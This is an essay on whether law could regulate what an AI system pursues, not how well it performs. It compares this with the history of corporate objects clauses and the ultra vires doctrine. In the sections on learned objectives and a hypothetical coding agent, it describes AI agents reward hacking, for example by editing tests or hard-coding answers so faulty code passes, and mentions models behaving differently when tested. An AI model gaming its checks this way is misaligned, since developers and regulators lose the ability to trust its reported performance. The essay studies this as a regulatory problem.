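# Can law bound what an AI system pursues rather than how well it performs?

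## What would a legal limit on an AI system's objective say?

Under some product laws, a manufacturer may make an approved product work better with little further paperwork, but must go back to the regulator before offering it for a new purpose. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a roughly similar rule. Certain unplanned changes to a high-risk system, including a change to its intended purpose, require a new assessment.

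A legislature could try to extend the idea from the use on the label to the aims of the system. Such a law, an "objective-change rule", might let a developer improve a system's performance freely but require new approval if what the system pursues changes.

A rule that fixed an AI system's aims would be appealing because it would still permit progress. Developers update their models constantly, and a regulator who had to re-approve every gain in speed or accuracy would either delay useful work or approve everything without proper review. The rule also fits one common worry about AI, loss of human control, fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats loss of control as requiring both the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use that capability against people's intentions. Capability means how well a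 system can do a task when someone directs it to, and propensity means how it tends to behave when it has several options. A rule about aims would limit propensity but not capability. It would therefore not prevent misuse, since a model that writes good code can write malware for a criminal without any change in what it pursues.

Whether the rule could become workable law depends on what the phrase "what the system pursues" refers to, and that depends on how developers make these systems.

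### How a model comes by its behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. A modern AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far that output falls short of a target, then adjusts the weights so that the next attempt scores slightly better. In pre-training, developers repeat this over an enormous body of text and other material, typically training the model to predict the next word. In post-training, they refine the model, partly with examples of good work and partly by reinforcement learning.

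Reinforcement learning is the stage that matters most here. The model tries things, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. For mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from an automatic process called the grader. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one such grader. The team takes a real software fault from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the change that human programmers made to fix it. It restores the project to its state before the fix, gives the model a description of the fault and lets it work. A script then runs a set of tests that the team has already confirmed fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. The reward depends on whether the final code passes these tests, not on how the model produced it.

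During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each is a complete model that they can test, release or train further. The checkpoint is the natural unit for a lawyer, because an approval has to apply to a particular version. Applying the objective-change rule would then always mean comparing the checkpoint the regulator approved with a later one.

The developer writes a scoring rule and a separate product description, but nobody writes a goal into the model itself at any stage of this process.

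### Three things "objective" can mean

The product description gives the *intended purpose*, the use for which a provider says a system is meant. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 3(12) of the Act ties this purpose to what the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. A court can read the intended purpose in these documents. The provider changes it by rewriting them, and retraining the system does not change it by itself.

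The scoring rule defines the *training objective*, the score or reward that training pushes a model to increase. It also exists in writing, as code, and a regulator with the right powers could demand a copy. But it captures only part of what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of next-word prediction, where the developer wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information, but training rewards the model for guessing the next word.

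The *learned objective* is what the trained model in fact tends to bring about, which may match neither the score nor the sales material. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem its standard form with a toy example. Suppose a developer trains an agent to find its way through mazes, giving a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A rule that rewarded reaching something red would have given the same rewards in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue door or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. Its training record is not enough to predict which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts a real case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin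 that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

How much the word "objective" implies here is disputed. Hubinger and colleagues reserve their strongest term, "mesa-objective", for a model that internally searches over options and ranks them by a criterion represented inside it. Many models may not work this way. Their weaker term, "behavioural objective", covers whatever goal an observer would infer from how a system acts, and they concede that in this sense even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is similarly cautious, describing AI systems as having shown misaligned goals "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all". The objective-change rule requires a tendency stable enough to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried yet. A bottle cap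 does not meet that standard, but a model could meet it without having a mesa-objective or a mind.

No single person determines an AI system's objective, which makes it awkward to regulate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship on liability for AI agents, traces an agent's ultimate objectives to pre-training, reinforcement learning, the operator's standing instructions, users' requests and the agent's accumulated memories, a mix that "no human fully controls or observes". Some of these inputs keep changing after training ends, so a rule that covered only retraining would miss them.

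### What the European Commission has said

European officials have already written down part of this distinction. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that works "for explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the phrase in paragraphs 24 and 25. Explicit objectives are goals the developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They may arise from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment.

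Paragraph 25 then distinguishes all of these objectives from the system's intended purpose. The Commission treats objectives as internal to the system, while the intended purpose is "externally oriented" and covers the setting in which people are to use the system and how they must operate it. For example, a corporate assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents with high accuracy and few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, which could limit the kind of documents it works from and the subjects users may ask about. The distinction starts from Recital 12 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles, which states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context.

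This is useful to anyone drafting an objective-change rule because the European Commission accepts that a system can have an objective its maker never stated, and that one may infer it from the system's behaviour. Explicit objectives in the Commission's sense are close to training objectives, and implicit ones are at least similar to learned objectives. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), an earlier guide for software developers, had interpreted the Act's "objectives" as the ones the provider defines, which would have left little room for unstated ones.

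The guidelines cannot be relied on for much, however. They are not binding (paragraph 7), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They are meant to help people decide whether software counts as an AI system, and a change in an implicit objective creates no duty to seek approval. They also classify both the reward a developer wrote and the goal an observer deduces as "internal", although the difficulty in the maze example is that these two differ.

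The Act's definition, including the word "implicit", closely follows one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose members revised their text in 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* shows that the revision removed the qualifier "human-defined" from "objectives". The OECD still holds that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started the development process. But it adds that the engineer may not know the objective when it is implicit in training data, as with a language model that learns to imitate human writing.

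A further problem is that the corporate assistant's stated objective, to answer with high accuracy and few failures, includes a measure of performance. Conversely, the Act's accuracy requirement measures performance by reference to a system's purpose. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the Commission has told Europe's standards bodies that accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". Performance can only be measured against a task, so a law that fixes objectives but leaves performance unrestricted must specify that task, or the two parts of the rule will conflict.

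### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a regulator has approved a coding agent, an AI system that works on software by itself, to repair faults. The developer then retrains it by reinforcement learning, with a grader that runs tests. The new version passes many more tests than the old one, partly because it makes better repairs and partly because, when a repair is hard, it sometimes edits the test so that the faulty program passes.

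The scenario is realistic, although how common such conduct is depends heavily on the model and the setting. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, reports that agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work or exploit the tests themselves. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this conduct by altering tests so that they contradict the task and counting how often models pass anyway. But *TensorBench* (2026), which has agents add features to a large programming framework, found adversarial conduct in at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. The other two reached 5.4% and 17.0%, mainly by writing tests that did not check anything.

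The closest match to the example is the Qwen Team's own experience, reported in *The Verification Horizon*. The team compares two versions of a model on three sets of repair tasks. One was trained on test results alone, and the other with a monitor that read through its actions and cut the reward for suspicious shortcuts. The first passed about 69% of tasks on average, but roughly 29 of those percentage points came from runs that the monitor flagged. The second passed about 61%, almost all of them cleanly, so it repaired more tasks without suspicious shortcuts, by some 20 points. This monitor mostly looked for the agent finding someone else's finished fix. Tampering with the expected test results turned up in only about 4% of training attempts, and those attempts succeeded less often than average, whereas the hypothetical agent has found a way to raise its score by tampering.

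Has it become better at its old objective, or has it acquired a new one?

Judged by its intended purpose, the system's objective has not changed, because the documents still describe a tool for repairing software faults. The objective-change rule therefore does not apply. The regulator might fairly dispute the size of the improvement, since tampering with a test does not repair a fault and should not count as performance of the approved task.

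If "objective" means the training objective, the agent has simply improved. The grader rewarded passing tests before and still does, and the agent now gets the reward more often, so again no approval is necessary. But when the developer notices the cheating, the fix is to change the reward by adding a penalty or a stricter grader, which changes the training objective. A rule that used this meaning would therefore require approval for the fix but not for the cheating. Developers who take cheating seriously would need approval often, because they have to keep changing the training objective. The Qwen Team updated its monitor after each interval of training because the model kept finding new shortcuts, and it concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model grows more capable.

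Two histories of the agent's learned objective fit the same facts. In the one most people would assume, the agent used to aim at producing working programs and now aims at passing tests, so its objective has changed. In the other, the old version was already disposed to get tests to pass by any available route, and honest repair was the only route it was competent to take. Its aim has then stayed the same and only its capability has grown, just as a maze agent that always headed for red things keeps the same aim when it first meets a red thing that is not a door. The objective-change rule calls for opposite legal results in the two histories, even though the pass rate is the same in both.

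### What the rule would have to satisfy

The objective-change rule can work only if a change in a model's capability is distinguishable in principle from a change in its objective. If "more capable" and "differently aimed" turn out to describe the same fact about a model, a statute cannot draw a line between them. The two histories of the coding agent show that this problem matters in practice.

Developers must also be able to improve a model's performance in training without changing what it pursues. If every substantial improvement in capability slightly shifts the learned objective, each one will need approval, and developers will not be free to improve performance in practice.

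Someone outside the company has to be able to detect a change of objective, using evidence that would survive a challenge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current methods unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave, and notes that some models act differently when they can tell they are being tested. Systems that keep adapting in use are even harder to check because, as the OECD observes, later adaptation can invalidate assurances that held at release.

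The rule must also resist evasion by people with money at stake. A provider who states a system's purpose as "assists with software engineering" instead of "repairs faults" can later make almost any change of purpose without breaking the rule. A provider required to keep the grader fixed can leave its code untouched and alter the mix of training tasks, which changes what the same grader ends up rewarding.

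These demands conflict. The intended purpose is the easiest of the three to check, but it is also the easiest to evade through careful drafting, and it did not cover the test-editing. The test-editing would show up, if anywhere, in the learned objective, which is the only one of the three that nobody has written down.

Lawmakers have tried to limit the aims of an artificial actor before. Company law once required a business to state its objects in its founding document, and under the doctrine of ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), an act outside those objects was void however well the company performed it. These limits did not last, even though judges could read a company's objects on paper, which they cannot do with a trained model's.

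## How did the law limit what companies could pursue, and why did the limits give way?

For most of their history, companies could exist only if a king, a parliament or, after American independence, a state legislature granted them a charter. The charter created the company, gave it powers and stated its purpose. Pollman, in *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (2021), finds the beginnings of a purpose clause as early as 625, in the charter of a monastery at Rebais whose monks were to pray for the church, the king and the country. American charters of the early nineteenth century were more commercial but still narrow. The Phoenix Insurance Company of New York was chartered in 1807 "to carry on and extend the business of insurances", and its charter listed the kinds it could sell: fire, inland transport, marine and life.

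The purposes were narrow because a charter was a bargain. A company spent private money on a canal, turnpike or bridge, and in return the state often gave it a monopoly, the right to set tolls or the power to take land compulsorily. Most American business corporations before 1800 did this kind of work. Investors also relied on the stated purpose. According to Pollman, merchants, farmers and landholders invested in companies whose services they used, and a specific purpose clause helped them prevent competitors or monopolists who might raise prices from gaining control of those companies.

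A company that acted outside its chartered purposes faced two sanctions. Under the doctrine of ultra vires, the act was void, or the shareholders could have a court undo it. Under a procedure called quo warranto ("by what authority"), the state could take back the charter of a company that had abused or neglected its privileges. Pollman calls this an imperfect remedy but a powerful last resort. It was also blunt, since dissolving a canal company for going into banking would have deprived the public of its canal operator. Voidness was more precise because it affected only the offending transaction, and it didn't require any official to act. Either party to a contract could argue in court that it was void, so in practice enforcement was often left to whichever side stood to gain by not paying.

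### The carriage-maker that bought a railway

Britain began to replace individual charters with registration in 1844. Under the Companies Act 1862, founders filed a memorandum of association with an objects clause they had drafted themselves. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the leading case on the effect of such a clause, *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche*, in 1875.

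The Ashbury company's objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages, engines and other railway equipment, to carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", and to trade in materials such as timber, coal and metals. It bought a concession for a railway in Belgium, engaged a contractor named Riche to build the line and paid out large sums. It then repudiated the contract, and when Riche sued, the company argued that its objects did not cover building a railway.

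The words "general contractors" seemed to answer that. The Lords read them in light of the words beside them and took them to cover only contracts related to engineering, because a wider reading would have let the company make any contract at all, including insurance. So even the case that established the strict rule depended partly on how broadly the court read two words.

Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the contract afterwards, and the judges in the court below had split evenly on whether shareholders could do that. Mr Justice Blackburn thought that a corporation can contract as freely as a person unless Parliament takes that ability away, and he saw no sign in the 1862 Act that it had. On this view, an objects clause is an instruction from the owners to the managers, which the owners can waive.

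The House of Lords unanimously disagreed. A company created by statute has only the capacity the statute gives it, and the 1862 Act gave this one the capacity to pursue its registered objects. *Objects and Powers in Company Law*, an article in the Sydney Law Review, explains that the doctrine made a company incapable of a legally effective act outside its objects, rather than placing it under a duty to stay within them. Shareholders can therefore ratify what their directors did without authority only if the company itself could have authorised it. Even a unanimous vote does not change this, because the shareholders are still voting as members of a company with the same limited capacity.

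There was also a practical reason why shareholders could not waive the limit. It was supposed to protect creditors as well as shareholders, by stopping the company from spending its funds on unauthorised ventures.

### Two American leases

The US Supreme Court followed the *Ashbury* decision in *Thomas v. Railroad Company* (1879), a case about a short New Jersey railway. In 1863 the Millville and Glassboro Railroad Company leased its whole line, with the buildings and rolling stock, to three men for twenty years in return for half of the gross takings. The company could end the lease at any time but would owe the men the value of the remaining years. It ended the lease in 1868, and arbitrators put the loss at $159,437.07. A New Jersey court set that award aside, and the men sued for damages.

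The Court awarded the lessees nothing. The railroad's charter allowed it to make contracts for carrying goods and passengers, but the Court held that this did not permit it to lease the entire railroad to someone else. A company's charter is "the measure of its powers", and a list of some powers excludes all others. The Court added that a railroad received its privileges in exchange for serving the public, so it could not pass that duty on without the state's consent. Because the lease was void, the company was legally bound to abandon it as soon as possible and did not owe damages for doing so.

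The Supreme Court gave the strongest American statement of the doctrine in *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891). Central Transportation ran railway sleeping cars. In February 1870 the Pennsylvania legislature extended the company's existence by ninety-nine years and empowered it to lease its "railway cars and other personal property" to other corporations. Eight days later the company leased practically everything it had to Pullman, a competitor. Pullman received 119 cars, contracts with sixteen railroads and all the patents for ninety-nine years, at a rent of $264,000 a year. Central also promised to stay out of the business. Pullman ran the cars until 1886 and then refused to pay the last $198,000 of rent.

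Central lost, although the legislature seemed to have authorised the lease. The Court read the 1870 act as confirming only the company's ordinary business of hiring out cars, because a legislature that extends a company's existence presumably does not want it to stop performing its public duty soon afterwards. It held the lease "wholly void", even though Pullman had benefited from it for sixteen years.

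The Supreme Court gave three reasons for the doctrine. People who deal with a corporation must take notice of its legal limits, shareholders should not bear risks they never undertook, and "above all" the public has an interest in keeping corporations within the powers the law gave them. The Court also distrusted companies that wrote their own purposes. It said courts should interpret any ambiguity in those companies' powers against them, because founders who incorporated under a general law defined the powers "without any supervision of the legislature or of any public authority".

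Central's lawyer had proposed a different way to enforce a company's purpose. He argued that if a company gives up the work it exists to do, the state may bring quo warranto, but the other party to the contract should not be able to use the property without paying rent. The Court rejected this argument. According to Carpenter, in *Should the Doctrine of Ultra Vires Be Discarded?* (1923), the Court's later decision in the same dispute, in 1898, allowed Central to recover the reasonable value of property that no longer existed and so could not be returned.

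### Drafting around the clause

From 1890, English law let a company's shareholders change its objects by special resolution if a court confirmed the change. From 1948, the court had a role only if dissenting shareholders objected. But a company whose original objects were broad enough never needed to change them.

Courts had long accepted that a company could do whatever was reasonably incidental to its objects, so a carriage-maker could rent a factory or borrow money even if its memorandum mentioned neither. *Objects and Powers in Company Law* recounts that drafters wrote such powers in anyway, then added other businesses the company might one day want to enter. Judges responded by identifying a company's main object and treating everything else on the list as a means to it. In *Re German Date Coffee* (1882), a company had been formed to use a German patent for making coffee from dates.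 Germany refused the patent, and the court wound the company up because its main object had failed, even though the company was making date coffee without the patent.

Drafters then began to end the list with a paragraph declaring that every item was an independent object and none was subordinate to any other. The House of Lords considered such a paragraph in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), in which a rubber company had underwritten shares in an oil company. The rubber company's memorandum listed some thirty objects, covering almost every kind of business, and ended with the new paragraph. The Lords disliked the practice, and Lord Wrenbury complained that drafters were burying a company's real object under a mass of words. But the registrar of companies had accepted the memorandum and his certificate was conclusive, so the judges had to take the clause as it stood. *From Ultra Vires to Agency*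 (1986), an article in the Malaya Law Review, quotes Lord Parker's justification that an outsider "is entitled to assume that a company can do everything" its memorandum expressly authorises.

The courts restored part of the limit in *Re Introductions*, which ended in the Court of Appeal in 1969. A company set up to provide services to foreign visitors had gone into pig-breeding and borrowed from a bank to do it. Its memorandum included a power to borrow, and a final paragraph said that every item was an independent object. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Harman remarked that "you cannot convert a power into an object merely by saying so". The trial judge, Mr Justice Buckley, had held that a true object is something a company could carry on as its sole activity. Borrowing fails this test because nobody borrows except to use the money for something else. The company could therefore borrow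 only for its legitimate business, which did not include pig-breeding.

Buckley's test was less firm than it sounded. In *Re Horsley & Weight* (1982), a company had bought a pension for one of its directors, and a liquidator challenged the purchase. One paragraph of the memorandum let the company both grant pensions to staff and directors and give money to charity. Buckley, by then in the Court of Appeal, reasoned that a company could exist solely to give to charity and that a paragraph must be read as a whole, so granting pensions to directors was also an object. *Objects and Powers in Company Law* points out that, on this reasoning, a drafter might turn borrowing into an object after all by writing a paragraph that allowed the company "to borrow, and to make grants for charitable purposes". The article also questions the test itself, since there is no obvious reason to limit a company's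 lawful objects to things it could do in isolation.

These two cases are the best evidence that the legal line itself was unclear. A limit on what an organisation pursues has to separate its ends from its means, and the same activity can be either. The coding agent that edits its tests raised the same problem, since passing tests might be a means to a working program or the agent's aim.

Another drafting device succeeded without such difficulty. In *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966), a company that developed housing estates had arranged finance for another developer for a fee. The customer refused to pay, arguing that finding finance for other people was outside Bell Houses' objects. But the company's memorandum allowed it to carry on any other business that its directors thought it could advantageously combine with its existing ones. The trial judge sided with the customer,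 but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that the directors' honest opinion was enough. An appeal court in British Columbia later gave full literal effect to a similar clause.

Readers of the long list in *Cotman* could at least see which businesses the company might enter, but the clause in *Bell Houses* made the limit depend on the opinion of the people it was supposed to limit. Both cases show what happened when the law required companies to state a purpose but let them choose how wide it was. Neither case is evidence that judges could not tell rubber from oil, or building houses from arranging loans.

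### The unpaid suppliers

The memorandum was a public document, and the law treated everyone who dealt with a company as having read it. This rule could be harsh, as *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953) showed. The company's objects were to make women's clothes, but it had moved into making veneered panels. When it became insolvent, the judge rejected claims for payment from the builder of its panel factory, a supplier of veneer and a supplier of coke for fuel.

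The coke supplier had the best case, because a dressmaking business could also use coke. But the order had come on notepaper that described the company as a maker of veneered panels. The supplier therefore knew what the coke was for, and the law presumed that it also knew panels were outside the company's objects, although it had never seen the memorandum. Such a creditor could not easily claim the value of the goods it had delivered instead. *Objects and Powers in Company Law* cites the case among those in which the courts refused that remedy if it would amount to enforcing the void contract indirectly.

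The line between dresses and veneered panels was clear, so people were objecting to the penalty rather than to any vagueness in the limit. The doctrine was meant to protect creditors, but here it left the creditors who had supplied the business unpaid, while the directors who had taken the company into panels did not bear that loss. Making such contracts void also rewarded opportunism. Pullman, for example, had used Central's cars and then refused to pay the last of the rent.

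By the middle of the twentieth century the ultra vires doctrine had few defenders. *Notes of Cases* (Furmston, 1961) said that the doctrine had once seemed to follow logically, even inevitably, from the nature of a company, but that lawyers now widely felt it produced only injustice. The Cohen Committee, an official British review, had already recommended abolishing it. *Ultra Vires Reform*, Goldenberg's survey for law reformers in Alberta, found a general consensus among businessmen, reformers and draftsmen that the doctrine had "outlived its usefulness", a phrase taken from the company lawyer L. C. B. Gower.

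### How judges softened the rule

American judges often announced the strict rule and then declined to follow it. Carpenter collected the contradictions in their rulings. Courts called ultra vires contracts void because the corporation had no power to make them. Yet the same courts held that a corporation could get good title to property it had no power to acquire, and that only the state could object. They also held that a corporation had to pay tax on a business it was not authorised to run. They disagreed about whether a bank that held shares beyond its powers had to bear a shareholder's liabilities. Carpenter quotes one judge who, after long study, declared the law to be in "hopeless and inextricable confusion".

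Carpenter traced much of this to two incompatible ideas of what a corporation is. If it is an artificial thing made by the state, it has only the powers the state gave it, and any contract beyond them is void. If it is a group of people acting together, it has general powers but is forbidden to use some of them, and a forbidden contract may still bind. In most American states that took the second view, neither side could enforce a contract that both had yet to perform, but a party that had received the benefit of the other's performance had to pay for it.

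English law had two rules at the same time for contracts outside a company's authorized purposes. A company with a royal charter had the legal capacity of a natural person, so such contracts were valid, although the Crown could revoke the charter as a punishment. A company formed under a statute lacked that capacity, so such contracts were void. Carpenter saw no sufficient reason for the difference. The rule for chartered companies shows that a legal system can limit a company's purposes without voiding contracts that exceed them, by leaving the state to enforce the limit.

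Implied powers created a subtler problem, because whether a loan or guarantee is incidental to a company's business often depends on why the company entered into it, which the other party may not know. In *Re Lee, Behrens* (1932), Mr Justice Eve asked whether a transaction was reasonably incidental to the business, made in good faith, and for the company's benefit. *From Ultra Vires to Agency* objects that good faith and benefit are irrelevant to a company's capacity to act. In the later case of *Charterbridge Corporation v Lloyds Bank*, Mr Justice Pennycuick also thought the benefit test inappropriate for powers that the memorandum gave expressly.

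The Court of Appeal tried to settle the matter in *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel Corporation*, decided in 1984 and usually cited by its 1986 report. A man named Shenkman controlled two companies. One owed about £860,000 to a business that British Steel had taken over, and Shenkman had personally guaranteed the debt. Under pressure from British Steel, the other company, Rolled Steel, took on part of the debt and guaranteed the rest. This reduced Shenkman's own exposure, and he broke Rolled Steel's rules by approving the arrangement without declaring his interest. British Steel knew that the guarantee did not serve any of Rolled Steel's purposes.

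Rolled Steel's memorandum gave the company a power to grant guarantees. *Objects and Powers in Company Law*, written after the trial but before the appeal, sets out the two ways of analysing the misuse of that power. If the power covers only guarantees given for the company's own purposes, the guarantee Rolled Steel gave was outside it and is void against everyone, including an innocent lender. If instead the company has a general power to give guarantees and the directors have a duty to use it properly, the guarantee was an abuse of a power that existed. A lender can then enforce it unless it knew of the abuse, and in some circumstances the shareholders can approve the guarantee.

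The Court of Appeal chose the second analysis. Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson called the difference between lack of capacity and abuse of powers "the critical distinction" (quoted on legalguide.ie). British Steel still lost because it knew about the abuse.

*From Ultra Vires to Agency* urges Singapore's courts to reject the decision. It argues that a company's powers need a purpose to guide them, and that a court that upholds every use of a power regardless of purpose has given up limiting the company. *Corporate Gifts and Ultra Vires* (1989) reports that many lawyers had welcomed the decision for clearing up the confusion, but it already questions how much of the decision had survived two later rulings.

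The article is right that *Rolled Steel* narrowed ultra vires, but purpose still decided the case. The court examined why the directors had given the guarantee and what British Steel knew about it. The judges had made purpose a question of people's conduct, and an outsider who had acted in good faith no longer lost out if the directors' purpose was improper.

### How legislatures gave way

In the United States, the move away from specific purposes began decades before the Supreme Court's strictest decisions. According to Pollman, it began as a response to corruption. Charters were valuable, legislators decided who got them, and politicians and their allies often held the shares. States first standardised the terms for certain industries, such as turnpikes and manufacturing, which also saved work for small governments. They then passed general incorporation laws, which let anyone form a company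 on the same terms by filing a document. Eventually, many state constitutions prohibited special charters.

General incorporation laws did not immediately let companies pursue any purpose they chose. Pennsylvania's law of 1836 required the attorney general and the governor to examine each application, and the governor could refuse one if its lawfulness was in doubt. Some early laws covered only a short list of manufacturing businesses. Connecticut's law of 1837 allowed manufacturing, mining, quarrying "or any other lawful business", though Pollman thinks its drafters probably did not mean to include activities, such as banking, that other statutes restricted. By 1875 general incorporation laws generally allowed any lawful business, with exceptions mainly for railroads and banks.

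Railroads also strained the charter system. Their routes changed and their companies merged, and legislatures struggled to keep up with requests to amend charters. The Pennsylvania Railroad wanted a national network, but its charter confined it to railroad transport within the state. After years of building political influence, it persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company for general business purposes, and it used that company to buy lines elsewhere. The limit in the original charter was clear to everyone, but the railroad had the influence to get around it.

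By the late 1880s, when New Jersey passed its permissive laws letting companies own shares in other companies, the change to general purpose clauses was largely under way, as Pollman observes. Competition among states for incorporations, which many accounts of American company law emphasise, therefore cannot have started the change, though it probably made it harder for any state to go back.

Britain removed the limits more slowly, and by statute. It had to protect people who dealt with companies when it joined the European Communities, so the European Communities Act 1972 covered anyone who dealt in good faith with a company on a transaction its directors had decided on. The Companies Act 1989 ended challenges to a company's acts for lack of capacity under its memorandum, and allowed a company to state its object simply as carrying on business as a general commercial company. Under section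 31 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. Under section 39, no one can challenge the validity of a company's act for lack of capacity under its constitution.

Section 25 of Singapore's Companies Act provided that an act was not invalid "by reason only" of a company's lack of capacity. *From Ultra Vires to Agency* criticizes the section for not defining when a company lacked capacity. Because of this gap, lawyers in Singapore still had to study the old English cases to apply the section.

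### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Corruption explains why legislatures stopped writing purpose clauses, but not why the clauses stopped naming specific purposes. A general law can treat every applicant alike and still require a specific purpose. Britain's 1862 Act did so, and the House of Lords decided *Ashbury* under it. The second half of Pollman's account attributes the loss of specific purposes to pressure from businesses that wanted room to expand.

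Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, whose work Pollman discusses, explain why investors did not resist. Many early shareholders were also customers. A merchant who had invested in a local turnpike wanted the road, and would have been poorly served if the company had moved into a more profitable trade. Later investors wanted profit, which Hansmann and Pargendler call "the fungible good par excellence", and cared little which business it came from. The evidence fits this explanation well. Railroads and banks, the exceptions that survived longest in the general incorporation laws, were businesses whose particular service mattered to the public. The Supreme Court similarly accepted in the Pullman case that an ordinary manufacturer could lease out all its property but a carrier of passengers could not. Founders could still write a narrow clause under general incorporation, but the great majority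 adopted broad standard wording. However, promoters and managers drafted the clauses, so the broad wording may reflect their preferences more than those of investors.

Shareholders' indifference does not explain why creditors and the public lost the protections that courts had claimed for them. Leacock (2006) gives a more legal explanation in the subtitle of *Rise and Fall of the Ultra Vires Doctrine*, "A Triumph of Experience Over Logic". The subtitle fits the courts' decisions. If a company has no power to act outside its objects, it should not matter whether shareholders approved, the contract was performed or the result was fair, but judges were repeatedly unwilling to decide cases that way. The experience of unpaid suppliers was a reason to change the penalty, which the 1972 Act did by protecting outsiders who acted in good faith, but it did not require the law to let companies pursue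 whatever they liked.

Courts were sometimes unsure whether an activity fell within a company's stated purposes, but this uncertainty was probably not the main reason the limits gave way. It was worst when courts had to separate objects from powers or decide what was incidental to a business, and those questions would have troubled even a legislature determined to keep the limits. Yet the law keeps other vague standards, such as reasonable care, when enough people want the protection they give. The long lists of objects, the deference to directors' opinions, the Pennsylvania Railroad's holding company and the phrase "any lawful business" came from people who wanted wider purposes, not from difficulty in interpreting a stated purpose. By then, few of those with the power to refuse had a reason to.

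Under the 2006 Act, a British company may still restrict its own objects. Directors who ignore the restriction can be liable to the company, but the contract they made with an outsider remains valid.

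## Which legal limits on purpose still work?

The law can enforce a limit on purpose without making a transaction void. It can give someone the right to stop an act in advance, let a court undo a decision made for the wrong reason, or make the people who made that decision pay. Company law kept such limits after ultra vires lost its force. It also kept some of that doctrine's severity for charities and public bodies.

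### Delaware's version of ultra vires

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 124 of the state's corporation law begins with the rule that no act or transfer is invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it (*Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, Delaware Code, 2012). Under that rule, Pullman could not have avoided paying the last of its rent by calling the lease void.

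The section then lists three proceedings in which a company's lack of power can still be raised. A stockholder can ask a court to forbid the act. The company, or stockholders suing on its behalf, can claim damages from the directors or officers responsible. Finally, under the current Delaware Code, the attorney general can sue to dissolve the company or to stop the unauthorised business, which is roughly what Central's lawyer proposed in 1891. If stopping the act would break a contract, the court may set the contract aside if that is fair. It may then compensate the other party for its losses, but not for expected profit.

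A stockholder who waits too long loses the chance to stop a deal. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a stockholder challenged a merger that had allegedly violated the company's charter. The stockholder had not tried to prevent the merger, so the Delaware Court of Chancery held that section 124 barred the claim to invalidate it. But the court let the claim that the directors had breached their duties by approving the merger go ahead. A Widener Law blogger was surprised, having thought the section covered only true ultra vires claims. The law firm Morris James drew the practical lesson, in *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute*, that the section protects some completed deals but does not limit suits for breach of duty.

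Section 124 has little effect when a charter permits any lawful business. Such a charter still excludes unlawful business, though, and *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* argues that the purpose clause still matters to the directors' duty of good faith.

### Finding out why directors acted

British law limits the purposes for which directors may use each of their powers, even when the company's objects are unrestricted. Section 171(b) of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred". The leading recent decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015).

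The board of JKX, an oil and gas company, believed that two shareholders who together held 39% of its shares were trying to gain control without paying a proper price. In formal notices, the board asked them about any agreement between them, and they denied having one. The company's articles let the board suspend a shareholder's votes if it had reasonable cause to believe such an answer was false. Six days before the annual meeting, the board suspended both shareholders' votes, which made it likely that resolutions they opposed would pass.

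The court first had to decide what the power was for, since the articles did not say. Lord Sumption inferred its purpose from the article's wording, its effect and the business context. The board could suspend a shareholder's votes only when the shareholder had failed to give proper information, and the suspension ended seven days after the shareholder supplied it. The power therefore existed to obtain information, to protect the company from making decisions without it, and to penalise shareholders who withheld it, but not to win a vote.

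The directors' own purpose was a separate question of fact. Six of the seven who took part gave evidence. The trial judge found that one had mainly wanted the information, another had given about equal weight to the information and the vote, and the other four had treated defeating the two shareholders as a worthwhile aim in itself. Nobody disputed that they honestly meant to help the company, but the judge still set the suspension aside. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court restored it.

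Courts check what directors say about their motives against other evidence. In *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), which Lord Sumption discusses, directors issued new shares to a bidder they favoured and said the company needed capital. The need was real, but after a 28-day trial the judge found that it was not yet critical and that the company normally met such needs by borrowing. He concluded that the directors had mainly wanted to dilute the holdings of shareholders who opposed the bid.

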